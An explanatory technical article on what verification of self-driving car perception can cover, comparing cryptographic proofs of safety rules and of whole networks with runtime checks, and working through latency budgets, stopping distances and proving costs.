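# Inference-level and end-to-end verification of autonomous driving perception: what can be checked in time, and what is left unchecked

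## The perception pipeline and what it can mean to verify it

A self-driving car's perception stack is the software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the road ahead. It relies mainly on large neural networks, and the car uses its description to steer and brake. Evidence that this description is sound would be useful to regulators, other vehicles and the manufacturer. "Verifying perception" can mean several things, which differ in the resources they require and the errors they catch. These differences depend largely on a method's verification boundary, the line between the steps it covers and the steps its users take on trust.

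*Hermes' Seal* (2026), by Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, proposes drawing that line close to the end of the stack. The proposal is for cars that broadcast what they detect to any vehicle nearby. One car may have a clear view of a cyclist whom a building hides from another, but the receiving car knows nothing about the sender. The sender would therefore attach a cryptographic proof that its outputs satisfy a published safety rule, without proving the computation that produced them. How much this leaves unverified depends on what happens between the camera and the output.

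### From camera frame to brake command

A car is travelling at 30 mph towards a temporary stop sign at a set of roadworks. If the sign were permanent, some systems would hardly use perception at all. The *Perception component design* for Autoware, an open-source driving platform, does not include stop signs in its list of object classes. An Autoware car stops at a stop sign because the sign is on the map, and according to Autoware's *Stop line* mapping guide, the planning software uses only stop lines that the map links to a stop sign. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the map supplies what is already known and live processing can concentrate on changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A sign that workers put up this morning may not be on any map, so the car's cameras have to find it.

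The camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors with a camera that produced 1,920 by 1,080 pixels 30 times a second, or about 6.2 million colour values per frame. Preprocessing software reads the frame, resizes it and converts its colours to the format that the network takes as input. This step can affect the result. For example, if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across, a distant sign that was 30 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide.

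The network takes the resized array and outputs far more candidate detections than there are objects. In one output mode, the detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) produces 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for a box and one score for every object class. Most candidates correspond to nothing of interest, and several may describe the same stop sign.

Post-processing reduces these candidates to a usable list. It first drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold. The remaining boxes still include near-copies, which non-maximum suppression removes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In a face-detection example in *Introduction to Computer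 Vision* (2026), 60 detections passed the threshold and suppression left two. Some detectors don't need suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* can run with it or in a mode that outputs at most 300 final detections directly, so the steps to verify depend on how engineers configure the model.

Engineers choose the thresholds, and their choice can affect whether an object counts as detected. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five detectors side by side on simulated approaches to a stop sign. They set any score below 0.20 to zero and then required the average of the five to reach 0.75. If four detectors score 0.90 and the fifth is set to zero, the average is 0.72, so the sign does not count as reliably detected.

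Suppose the frame yields a box, the label "stop sign" and a score of 0.82. The box gives a position in the image, but the car needs a position on the road. Fusion software finds one by combining data from several sensors, for example by matching the box to a cluster of lidar points. Tracking software then links detections across frames, gives each object a lasting identity and estimates its velocity. The tracker in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* accepts up to 12 streams of detections and publishes a list of tracked objects ten times a second, on a timer. If a detector misses a frame, the tracker still publishes, extrapolating from earlier frames. An entry in the list may therefore be based on several older frames and none of the latest, which complicates any claim that a given output came from a given image.

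Prediction forecasts the paths of the tracked objects over the next few seconds, including that of the van approaching from the side road. Planning uses the objects, the forecasts and the map to produce a trajectory, which here ends before the sign. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Sources differ on where perception ends. Autoware includes prediction in it, while *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* treats prediction as a separate module.

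The process is less orderly than this account suggests. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the software as a graph of components that run at different rates, each using the most recent data it has. In its drone example, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates twice a second, the planner runs 10 times a second and the flight controller runs 200 times a second.

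Some newer systems replace the separate steps with an end-to-end driving model, a single network that maps sensor data to a planned path or driving commands. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) names Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies adopting this design, and warns that it loses explicit perception outputs, which complicates validation. There may be no "stop sign, 0.82" to check. Modular designs still predominate, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a hybrid that is trained as a whole but still outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can validate them during driving. End-to-end verification, which means verifying every step from the sensor reading to the result, is unrelated to end-to-end driving.

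### Three questions behind one word

Verification can mean checking that the stated computation was really run. A manufacturer declares that its cars use a particular network with particular weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour. A regulator may want evidence that the output "stop sign, 0.82" came from running that network on a particular frame, and that nobody substituted an older version or typed in the number. This evidence would not show that the network detects signs well. Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and a low sun did the most harm to detection in their simulations, and a network that gives a sign in fog a score of 0.10 may still have run exactly as declared.

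Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. An engineer might try to prove that the score for this sign stays above 0.75 under any change of brightness up to some limit. Such a proof would cover images that no camera has ever recorded. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that these proofs are hard to obtain because networks can have billions of parameters and nobody knows how to write down, pixel by pixel, what the network should recognise. They give the example of lane markings, which are hard to define in terms of pixels, although it is easy to state how accurately a system should estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane. A proof also applies only to the network that the engineers analysed, and a car on the road could be running a different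 one.

A runtime check tests each output while the car drives to decide whether that output is acceptable. The test may be a rule about confidence and distance, or a comparison with a second sensor. It can also come later in the pipeline. Waymo, for example, has a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Mitra and colleagues point out that the actual state of the world is available in simulation and in instrumented experiments but not at runtime, so every runtime check relies on some substitute for it. For example, a rule that requires a confidence score of at least 0.75 accepts a detection scored 0.82 even if the detected object does not exist.

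### Zero-knowledge proofs and commitments

Checking a computation is simple if the checker can repeat it, but a car manufacturer will not give its model weights and camera footage to every passing vehicle. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. The prover, here usually the vehicle, makes the proof, and the verifier, perhaps another car or a regulator, checks it. Both know the public inputs, called the instance, but only the prover knows the secret inputs, called the witness. In the stop-sign case, the label and the threshold of 0.75 could be public and the score of 0.82 secret.

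Such a proof system must satisfy three conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of convincing the verifier of a false statement. A car whose secret score is 0.60 therefore has almost no chance of producing a valid proof that the score reaches 0.75. But soundness applies only to the score used in the proof. If the car's software replaces 0.60 with 0.82 before the proof begins, the proof is valid because 0.82 is above 0.75.

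To prove a statement, someone must first write it as a circuit, a set of additions and multiplications over the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a very large prime. Results wrap round to zero at *p*. Decimals don't fit this format, so Hasan and colleagues multiply them by a scaling factor. With a factor of 100, 0.75 becomes 75. Comparisons must also be expressed as additions and multiplications. One common way to prove that a score of 82 is at least 75 is to write the difference, 7, in a small fixed number of binary digits. The circuit checks that each digit *b* satisfies *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits represent the right difference. If the score is 60, the difference is −15, which wraps round to *p* − 15 and is far too large to fit in those digits.

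Each multiplication gives one equation, or constraint, of the form *a* × *b* = *c*. A proof can be short because all these equations fold into one. In Groth16, the proof system that Hasan and colleagues use, each of the *n* constraints corresponds to a fixed number, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. The prover constructs three polynomials, *A*, *B* and *C*, whose values at *r*ᵢ are the two factors and the product in constraint *i*. All the constraints hold exactly when *A*(*x*)*B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*) equals zero at every one of those numbers. That is the same as saying that some polynomial *H* satisfies

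*A*(*x*)*B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*)*t*(*x*), where *t*(*x*) = (*x* − *r*₁)(*x* − *r*₂)…(*x* − *r*ₙ).

A single broken constraint makes this impossible. The verifier can compare the two sides at one random point and almost always catch a false claim, because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. With a million constraints and a prime of typical size, around 10⁷⁶, a false claim has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. The prover must not know the test point in advance, so a trusted party hides it inside the proving and verifying keys, then destroys its own copy.

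The verifier thus does little work, and the amount is nearly independent of the circuit's size. A Groth16 proof is about 128 bytes. The prover, however, must calculate a value for every part of the circuit, construct the polynomials and carry out computationally intensive cryptographic operations on them. Hasan and colleagues note that proving time rises in proportion to the number of constraints. Reproducing a neural network takes a vastly larger circuit than comparing a few numbers, and published systems have needed from tens of seconds to hours for a single proof.

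A related tool, the commitment, lets a car fix secret data now and reveal it later. The car feeds the data *m* and a random secret *s* into a hash function, which scrambles them into a short value *c* = *H*(*m*; *s*), and publishes *c*. If an investigator later asks about the stop sign, the car reveals *m* and *s*, and the investigator recomputes the hash and checks that the result matches *c*. A commitment should be binding, so that the car cannot find different data that give the same *c*, and hiding, so that *c* reveals nothing about *m*. Hiding requires the random secret, because without it an outsider could hash all 101 scores from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. Binding prevents the car from changing the data after a crash, but it does not ensure that the score was true when the car committed to it.

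### Two boundaries and a misleading name

End-to-end verification of the stop-sign detection would require evidence that the camera captured this frame, that the software resized it as declared, that the declared network processed it, and that thresholding, duplicate removal, fusion and tracking ran correctly. Hasan and colleagues consider the neural-network part alone too computationally demanding to prove while driving. They define inference-level verification as verifying specific outputs "relative to defined safety constraints". In their stop-sign case, the circuit takes the score and the distance as given, without checking how they were produced, and compares the score with a confidence threshold and the distance with a safe stopping distance.

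Inference-level verification is easily confused with verifiable inference. In machine learning, "inference" means running a trained network on an input, and cryptographers use "verifiable inference" for a proof about that computation. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as certifying that a prediction is exactly what the specified model produces on the declared input. If *f* is the network, θ its secret weights, *x* the image and *ŷ* the prediction, the statement to prove is *f*_θ(*x*) − *ŷ* = 0, and the circuit has to contain the network. Such a full-inference proof could establish, for example, that the network gives the image a score of 0.82. Inference-level verification avoids that proof and establishes only that 0.82, a number the car supplied, is at least 0.75.

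Hasan and colleagues write that successful verification gives assurance that "the underlying inference was computed correctly", but they later acknowledge that nothing in the framework enforces that the claimed model ran on real sensor data. The later statement is the accurate one, because their stop-sign circuit contains no part of a network.

A full-inference proof is still far from end-to-end verification. It shows that the network produced its output from a declared input, but not that the input is what the car's camera just captured. Someone could feed the genuine network a photograph of a stop sign taken last year, and the proof would still be valid. The proof also doesn't cover fusion and tracking unless the circuit includes them.

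### Coverage of steps, inputs and frames

Coverage, meaning how much a check reaches, has to be measured in more than one way. Coverage of pipeline steps is the share of the chain from camera to result that lies inside the verification boundary. Coverage of inputs is the range of possible sensor readings for which a conclusion holds. Vassilev and colleagues simulated 972 combinations of weather, light and obstruction in one set of experiments and 1,056 in another. These are substantial tests, but they sample only a tiny part of what a camera might record. A formal proof over a set of images covers every image in that set, but no others.

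Frame coverage is the share of frames that are checked. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, a car moves about 45 centimetres between frames. If it proves something about one frame in ten, it travels about 4.5 metres between proofs. Such gaps matter under the safety criterion of Vassilev and colleagues, which requires confidence in a stop sign to reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, about 25.6 metres on a dry road, and to stay at or above that level as the car gets closer. A sudden drop could lead the decision software to release the brakes too early, so a single good frame is poor evidence of a safe approach.

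| Check | Pipeline steps | Inputs | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-level verification | The rule applied to the outputs | One set of outputs per proof | Those with a proof |
| Full-inference proof | The network's computation | One declared input per proof | Those with a proof |
| End-to-end verification | Every step from sensor to result | The readings behind one result | Those with complete evidence |
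| Formal verification before release | The network, or a model of the wider system | Every input in a defined set | Any whose input falls in the set, if the car runs the analysed network |
| Runtime check | The output or planned path under test | The current one | Those on which the check runs |

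## How much time there is to check a result

A check can prevent a collision only if it finishes while the car can still act on the result. The camera, the perception and planning software, and the brakes all add latency, the time from an event or input to the result. The check has to fit into the time that remains, which limits what the car can verify before it acts.

### From the camera to the brakes

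Driving software often runs at a slower rate than the cameras that feed it. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer at Sony Honda Mobility. Its cameras deliver 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds (ms), and its lidar delivers a scan every 50 ms, while perception and planning run in 100 ms cycles. The measured time from the camera's exposure to the planner's output averaged 296 ms, within a design budget of 350 ms. That budget excludes the motion controller and the car's physical response.

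*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates that a remotely driven vehicle took about 270 ms to carry out a steering command. The researchers could not measure this delay directly, so they subtracted the other delays from the total. Brakes may respond faster or more slowly.

The table uses these figures to give a rough time budget for a stop sign that comes into view just after an exposure. It assumes that the planner accepts an object only after three detections in a row.

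| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next cycle | Up to 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Exposure to planned path | 296 ms on average | 396 ms |
| Two more cycles, for the second and third detections | 200 ms | 596 ms |
| Physical response | About 270 ms | 866 ms |

Hasan and colleagues allow a reaction time of one second in their stop-sign example. That would leave 134 ms for a check, or 80 ms if the planned path took the full 350 ms. The figures come from two different vehicles, so they show the scale of the problem, not the exact time available in any one car.

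An end-to-end driving model can take up all the available time, leaving none to check its output. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms per inference on a workstation graphics card, just inside the 100 ms it gives as the typical requirement. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports 703.8 ms for one trajectory from the same model before optimisation and 155.4 ms afterwards, so a latency figure is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and software used. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports median latencies from 63 ms to more than 4 seconds for public driving models on an otherwise idle graphics card. In its latency measurements on board a full-scale vehicle, the two models with the highest benchmark scores were too slow, and neither completed a trip. The paper therefore uses laboratory inference time only to rule models out.

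### Averages, tails and worst cases

Average latency is a poor guide to the slow frames, which may be the ones that matter. Engineers describe these slow cases with percentiles. One result in a hundred takes longer than the 99th percentile, so a system that produces ten results a second exceeds it about once every ten seconds. According to *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the 95th and 99th percentiles matter as much as the mean in safety-critical control loops.

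A network's slowest result can take much longer than its average. In their 2022 measurements, Liu and colleagues found that LaneNet, a lane-detection network, took 82 ms on average and less than 160 ms in over 95% of runs, but 340 ms at worst. Reserving 340 ms for every frame would leave more than 180 ms unused on most of them, but if engineers reserve only 160 ms, they have to decide what the car does when a result is late, which could happen on up to one frame in twenty.

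Part of the variation in processing time comes from the scene. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might contain objects and then examine each one, so they take longer on a crowded street than on an empty road. Liu, Wang and Shi (2024), in *CPT*, ran eight networks for each of three perception tasks on more than 4,800 images and found that processing time varied much more for two-stage detectors than for single-stage ones. Other variation comes from the computer, where programs compete for the processor and copy large messages between one another. The order in which tasks run also affects the time. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports tests that timed the path from the lidar to the collision estimator in a simulated version of Autoware. The standard schedulers kept within 100 ms, and two modified ones kept the slowest result under 25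 ms.

The longest time measured in a test is not a guaranteed maximum. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches, pipelines and layers of memory make execution times so variable that a tight upper bound is hard to find. A cautious bound is easier to find, but it reserves time for cases that almost never occur. Monitoring during driving partly addresses this problem. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes TILDE, a tool that tracks how old the data behind each Autoware message is and detects missed deadlines as they happen.

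A check can also occasionally take much longer than usual. The circuit for a cryptographic proof has the same number of constraints whether the street is crowded or empty, which helps keep proof times steady, but competition for the processor can still delay a proof. Hasan and colleagues report their proof times, including the 8 ms for the stop-sign rule, as averages over 100 runs, which do not show how long the slowest proof took.

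### The cost of a delay in metres

The stopping-distance rule in Hasan and colleagues' example comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model associated with the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS gives the minimum gap that a car must keep from the vehicle in front:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*t* + *αt*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *αt*)²/(2*β*ₘᵢₙ) − *v*𝒻²/(2*β*ₘₐₓ)

*v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*𝒻 is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst behaviour from both. The rear car accelerates at the maximum rate *α* during its reaction time *t*, and the first two terms give the distance it covers in that time. It then brakes at only *β*ₘᵢₙ, the weakest braking expected of it. The front car meanwhile brakes as hard as possible, at *β*ₘₐₓ, and the last term subtracts the distance it covers before stopping.

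A stop sign does not move, so *v*𝒻 is zero and the last term disappears. If the approaching car does not accelerate, *α* is also zero. The remaining terms are *vt*, the distance the car covers before it starts braking, and *v*²/(2*β*ₘᵢₙ), the distance it covers while braking. A car that slows steadily from *v* to zero averages *v*/2 and takes *v*/*β*ₘᵢₙ seconds to stop, so it travels *v*²/(2*β*ₘᵢₙ).

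Hasan and colleagues set the braking rate to *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The formula becomes

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*).

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.41 m/s) takes about 25.6 m to stop, given a reaction time of 1 second and a friction coefficient of 0.75. It travels 13.41 m before it brakes and 12.22 m while braking.

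A check that delays braking by Δ*t* adds *v*Δ*t* to this distance. At 13.41 m/s, 10 ms adds about 13 cm and 100 ms adds 1.34 m. At 70 mph, 100 ms adds about 3.1 m. The braking distance does not change, because the car still starts to brake at the same speed.

An extra metre or so of stopping distance matters because a car loses much of its speed over a short distance at the end of a stop. Suppose it has exactly 25.6 m available and brakes 100 ms late. At the point where it should have stopped, it still needs 1.34 m to stop and is moving at √(2*μgv*Δ*t*), or about 4.4 m/s (10 mph). With a delay of 10 ms, it is moving at about 1.4 m/s (3 mph) at that point.

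The car still stops in time if the one-second reaction time already includes the check. The extra distance breaks the rule only when the whole chain, including the check, takes longer than *t*. A manufacturer that adds a slow check can keep to the rule by increasing *t*, but the car must then drive more slowly or recognise objects from further away.

Braking in a straight line is also the simplest case. When steering corrections arrive late, the car may drift further off course before the next one, and errors can build up. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving models with artificial delays. With delays of up to 100 ms, the models completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 ms, they completed no more than about 8%, and collision rates were at least 83%.

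*SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score was 75.6 with a 100 ms delay, 50.2 with 500 ms and 11.3 with one second. The car held its previous steering, throttle and brake commands until new ones arrived, and only then made its next decision. A one-second delay therefore also limited the car to one decision a second, so the test does not separate the effect of old information from that of infrequent decisions. Huang and colleagues point out that a controller can do better by following the last planned path while using fresh measurements of the car's own motion. How much a late check harms driving therefore depends partly on what the car does while it waits.

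### When a check is slower than the frames

Latency is the time a system takes to produce one result, and throughput is the number of results it completes per second. The Sony Honda computer takes about 300 ms to turn an exposure into a plan but starts a new cycle every 100 ms, so it is working on about three frames at any moment. It can overlap frames because each component finishes its part of the work within one cycle and passes the output on.

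A check that handles one frame at a time does not have this advantage. Suppose frames arrive every 100 ms and each check takes 150 ms. After ten seconds, 100 frames have arrived and the car has checked about 67. The newest frame has to wait for about 33 others, so its result will be about five seconds late. A car at 30 mph travels 67 m in that time. The backlog grows for as long as the car drives.

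Running two checks in parallel would prevent the backlog, since together they could complete about 13 a second, but each result would still arrive 150 ms after its frame. Skipping every second frame would also prevent the backlog, but would leave half the frames unchecked.

This choice already arises in perception. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured the lidar detectors in Autoware and Apollo, an open-source driving platform from Baidu. Apollo's detector took 116 ms per scan on average, on recorded data that supplied a new scan every 50 ms. Apollo processes only the newest scan when it finishes the previous one, and it dropped 52.7% of the scans. In a simulation where no scans could be dropped, the queue held more than 570,000 scans on average. Dropping old scans keeps the results recent, but a car that drops checks in the same way will leave some frames unchecked.

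A car can also process only selected frames and selected regions of each image, as PP-DNN does in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2026). PP-DNN shrinks each frame to 25 by 25 grey pixels and compares it with the previous one. A frame counts as critical if the picture has changed enough, a lightweight tracker has lost objects, the traffic situation calls for it, or too much time has passed since the last critical frame. PP-DNN then picks the regions that contain tracked objects and estimates how much computation each choice of region would need. For frames it does not process, it predicts the results from earlier detections and the motion of the tracked objects.

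The tests of PP-DNN used three networks sharing one graphics card, one each for objects, lanes and segmentation (labelling each pixel by type). The car needs all three results for the same moment before it can combine them. Without PP-DNN, the system tried to process every frame of a 30-frame-a-second dataset and produced combined results for 8.6% of frames. PP-DNN raised this to 62.5%. It also raised the share of objects detected, compared with processing every frame without a time limit, from 15% to 42%.

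The reported speed-up is less certain. The mean delay before a combined result fell from 1,989 ms to 349 ms, and the 99th percentile from 815 ms to 505 ms. The two starting figures cannot both describe the same set of results, because if 99% of results took 815 ms or less and the longest took 2,072 ms, the mean could not be as high as 1,989 ms. Even 349 ms is long compared with the budget above.

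The larger difficulty for verification is that PP-DNN predicts many of its results instead of running the object detector on the frame. The detector processed only 459 of the 2,629 frames, or 17%. A proof that a network ran on a given image could cover those frames, but not the rest, because the detector never ran on them. Selecting frames to check raises a similar problem, since a frame cannot be marked critical for the disappearance of an object that the tracker never registered.

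### Sharing a processor with perception

A check can delay the car's other computations even if nothing waits for its result. Proofs and neural networks both run well on graphics processors, and if they share one, they compete for its computing units and memory. Liu, Shin and colleagues note that work already running on the graphics processor cannot be interrupted, so an urgent detection may have to wait for a less urgent task to finish.

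Saito and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary processors. In an early version of their system, the main and auxiliary perception software shared one chip and overloaded it. They had to move the planner to a second chip, but communication between the chips added unpredictable delays. They later brought the planner back and moved the auxiliary software instead. A manufacturer could likewise give a check its own chip, but this would add cost and power consumption, and the data would still have to travel to that chip.

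Even a small slowdown in obstacle detection could matter, and ADPerf measured the slowdowns that altered lidar scans can cause. Pham and colleagues altered real scans from the nuScenes dataset in three ways: adding stray points just outside existing obstacles, placing copies of obstacles about three metres to the side, or moving obstacles closer together. They then ran two detectors, PointPillars (used in Apollo) and CenterPoint (used in Autoware), on the original and altered scans. The copied obstacles had the largest effect, raising CenterPoint's average latency by 11.5 ms. Stray points raised PointPillars' average latency by up to 6.2 ms.

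The researchers ran the detectors outside the full driving systems, so they had to estimate how many frames would be dropped. They added up the time by which each scan overran its 50 ms slot and counted a frame as dropped whenever the total passed a threshold. The paper reports that the 11.5 ms increase led to a "9% rise in the percentage of dropped frames" and puts the share of frames dropped with added obstacles at 16.25%. It does not make clear whether the 9% is a relative increase or nine percentage points.

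They also fed the reduced detections to Trajectron++, which predicts where other road users will go. With PointPillars, the predicted final positions moved by up to 0.34 m. With CenterPoint, which is faster and lost fewer frames, the changes were not statistically significant. The effect was limited partly because Trajectron++ never missed more than two frames in a row. Only 18.5% of the cars in the test scenes were moving, which may have made the effect smaller than it would be in busier traffic.

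The outcome was worse in a simulation of the complete Autoware system, where the car stopped and never completed a lane change after Pham and colleagues added four vehicles to the adjacent lane. It had completed the lane change in the original scenario. The added vehicles raised the share of frames that took more than 100 ms from 13.8% to 23%, and the researchers traced the failure to dropped frames. The tracker lost some vehicles for more than a second and treated them as new when they reappeared, with no history from which to predict their paths. The poor predictions led to constant replanning, which took up still more computing time. The experiment shows how missed frames can affect planning, but it does not isolate the effect of delay, because the added vehicles also changed the traffic.

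None of these tests involved a proof, but if a detector had to wait for an 8 ms proof on the same processor, the delay would be within the range that ADPerf produced. Hasan and colleagues timed only the proof steps, on a computer with an Intel Core Ultra 9 processor and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 graphics card. A carmaker would also need to measure how long perception takes with the proof running alongside it.

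### What has to finish first

A check has the strictest deadline when the car must complete it before acting, but not every action has to wait for a check. A car could start braking as soon as it detects an obstacle and require a completed check only before it releases the brakes or continues at speed. A slow check would then cause some unnecessary braking, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind, but it would not lengthen an emergency stop.

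The designer also has to decide what happens when a check is late. Xu and colleagues describe two common policies for late control tasks. The computer can let the late task finish and skip the next one, or it can stop the late task and start the next on time. They also describe rules that limit how many deadlines a task may miss, for example by requiring at least eight of every ten results to be on time. If such a rule were applied to checks, the car would carry on after an occasional slow proof but slow down after several in a row.

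Messages from other vehicles have a different deadline because they go stale. Under the European standard ETSI EN 302 637-2, cars broadcast their position and speed between one and ten times a second, and ETSI TS 103 324 sets the same range for messages about detected objects. Under the American standard SAE J2945/1, cars normally broadcast ten times a second. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves half a metre between messages at the highest rate and 5 m at the lowest. Making, sending and checking a proof adds further delay. In Hasan and colleagues' design, the receiver rejects any message whose timestamp falls outside an acceptable window, so even an accurate message is rejected if its proof takes too long.

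The receiver can estimate where the cyclist is now from the reported position and speed, but the proof does not cover that estimate. The receiver also has many messages to check. If 50 nearby cars each send ten messages a second and each proof takes 1 ms to verify, as in Hasan and colleagues' fastest tests, verification occupies a processor for half of every second.

An audit after the drive has no such deadline, provided that the car committed to its data during the drive, but throughput still limits it. A car that drives for an hour a day and produces ten results a second produces 36,000 results a day. Even if its computer checks them around the clock, it has only 2.4 seconds for each. Proofs of whole networks commonly take longer than that, so even an audit after the drive may be able to check only a sample of the results.

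## Why proving the whole network takes too long

A car can run a perception network in a fraction of a second, but a full-inference proof of the same run takes seconds, minutes or hours. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports both times for GPT-2, a small language model, on one machine. Producing the model's response took 95 ms, and proving it with an existing prover, zkGPT, took 148 s, about 1,560 times as long. Most of the extra time is spent turning the network into a statement that can be checked mathematically and committing to all the numbers involved.

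### Rounding the network and counting its multiplications

As in the stop-sign circuit, the prover must first turn decimals into whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*. It multiplies every weight and activation (a value that one layer passes to the next) by a scale factor and rounds the result down. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for ezkl and zkml, two general-purpose tools that convert trained networks into circuits.

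With a factor of 1,024, a weight of 0.37 becomes 378 and an activation of 1.3 becomes 1,331. Their product, 503,118, contains the factor twice, so the circuit has to divide by 1,024 before the next layer can use it. Arithmetic modulo *p* has no whole-number division, so the prover supplies a quotient of 491 and a remainder of 334, and the circuit checks that 503,118 = 491 × 1,024 + 334. The circuit must also check that the remainder is between 0 and 1,023. Without that check, a dishonest prover could supply 490 and 1,358, which satisfy the same equation.

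Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that RetinaNet, an object detector, scored 0.3753 on a standard measure of detection accuracy after rounding, compared with 0.3757 for the reference version. But the rounded network is still slightly different, so if the car drives on the decimal version, a proof about the rounded one does not quite cover the output the car used.

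Most of the arithmetic in an image network comes from its convolution layers. The second layer of VGG16, an image classifier that researchers often use as a benchmark, takes in 64 numbers for each pixel and produces 64 new ones. Each new number is a weighted sum of the 64 old numbers at that pixel and at its eight neighbours, which takes 9 × 64 = 576 multiplications. The layer therefore needs 64 × 576 = 36,864 multiplications per pixel.

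| Image size | Pixels | Multiplications in this layer | Numbers it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 37.7 million | 65,536 |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1.85 billion | 3.2 million |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,073,600 | 76.4 billion | 133 million |

A proof system that used one constraint per multiplication would need 76 billion constraints for this layer on a full camera frame, and VGG16 has 13 convolution layers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews twenty hardware designs for faster proving, and the largest benchmark it mentions has about one billion constraints.

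### Checking the sums without repeating them

Faster provers, which do not write a separate constraint for every multiplication, first commit to the weights and the other secret values the proof needs. The prover encodes each list of values as a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. It can later open the commitment at a single point by revealing the polynomial's value there, with a short proof that the value is correct. The weights stay the same from frame to frame, so one commitment to them can serve many proofs, but values that depend on the image need a new commitment for each frame.

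The prover then uses the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding up its terms. The protocol suits convolution layers because each output is a sum of products.

Suppose the weights are 2 and 5 and the activations are 3 and 4. The prover claims that 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. It encodes the weights as *w*(*x*) = 2 + 3*x*, which equals 2 at *x* = 0 and 5 at *x* = 1, and the activations as *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x*. It multiplies the two and sends the result:

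*q*(*x*) = 6 + 11*x* + 3*x*²

The verifier checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. It then picks a random number, say 10, and asks the prover to open both commitments at that point. The openings give *w*(10) = 32 and *a*(10) = 13. Their product is 416, which matches *q*(10) = 6 + 110 + 300.

A prover that claims 27 has to send a different polynomial, such as 7 + 11*x* + 2*x*². This polynomial passes the first check, because 7 + 20 = 27, but at *x* = 10 it equals 317, not 416. As in Groth16, a false claim has almost no chance of passing a test at a random point.

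A sum of 2ᵐ terms has *m* variables. Each round of the protocol fixes one variable at a random number and halves the number of terms, so the sum takes *m* rounds. A sum over every product in the VGG16 layer would take 26 rounds for a 32 × 32 image and 37 for a full camera frame. The verifier's work therefore grows very little, but the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of terms, because it has to process every term in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on.

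The prover can often shorten the sum too. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, but the verifier can check the result through one random combination of its entries. The prover combines the rows of one matrix into a single list and the columns of the other into a second list, which takes about *n*² steps, and then proves a sum of only *n* products. zkCNN, a 2021 prover for convolutional networks, uses a specialised method for convolutions. The number of multiplications is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, but not a direct measure of proving time.

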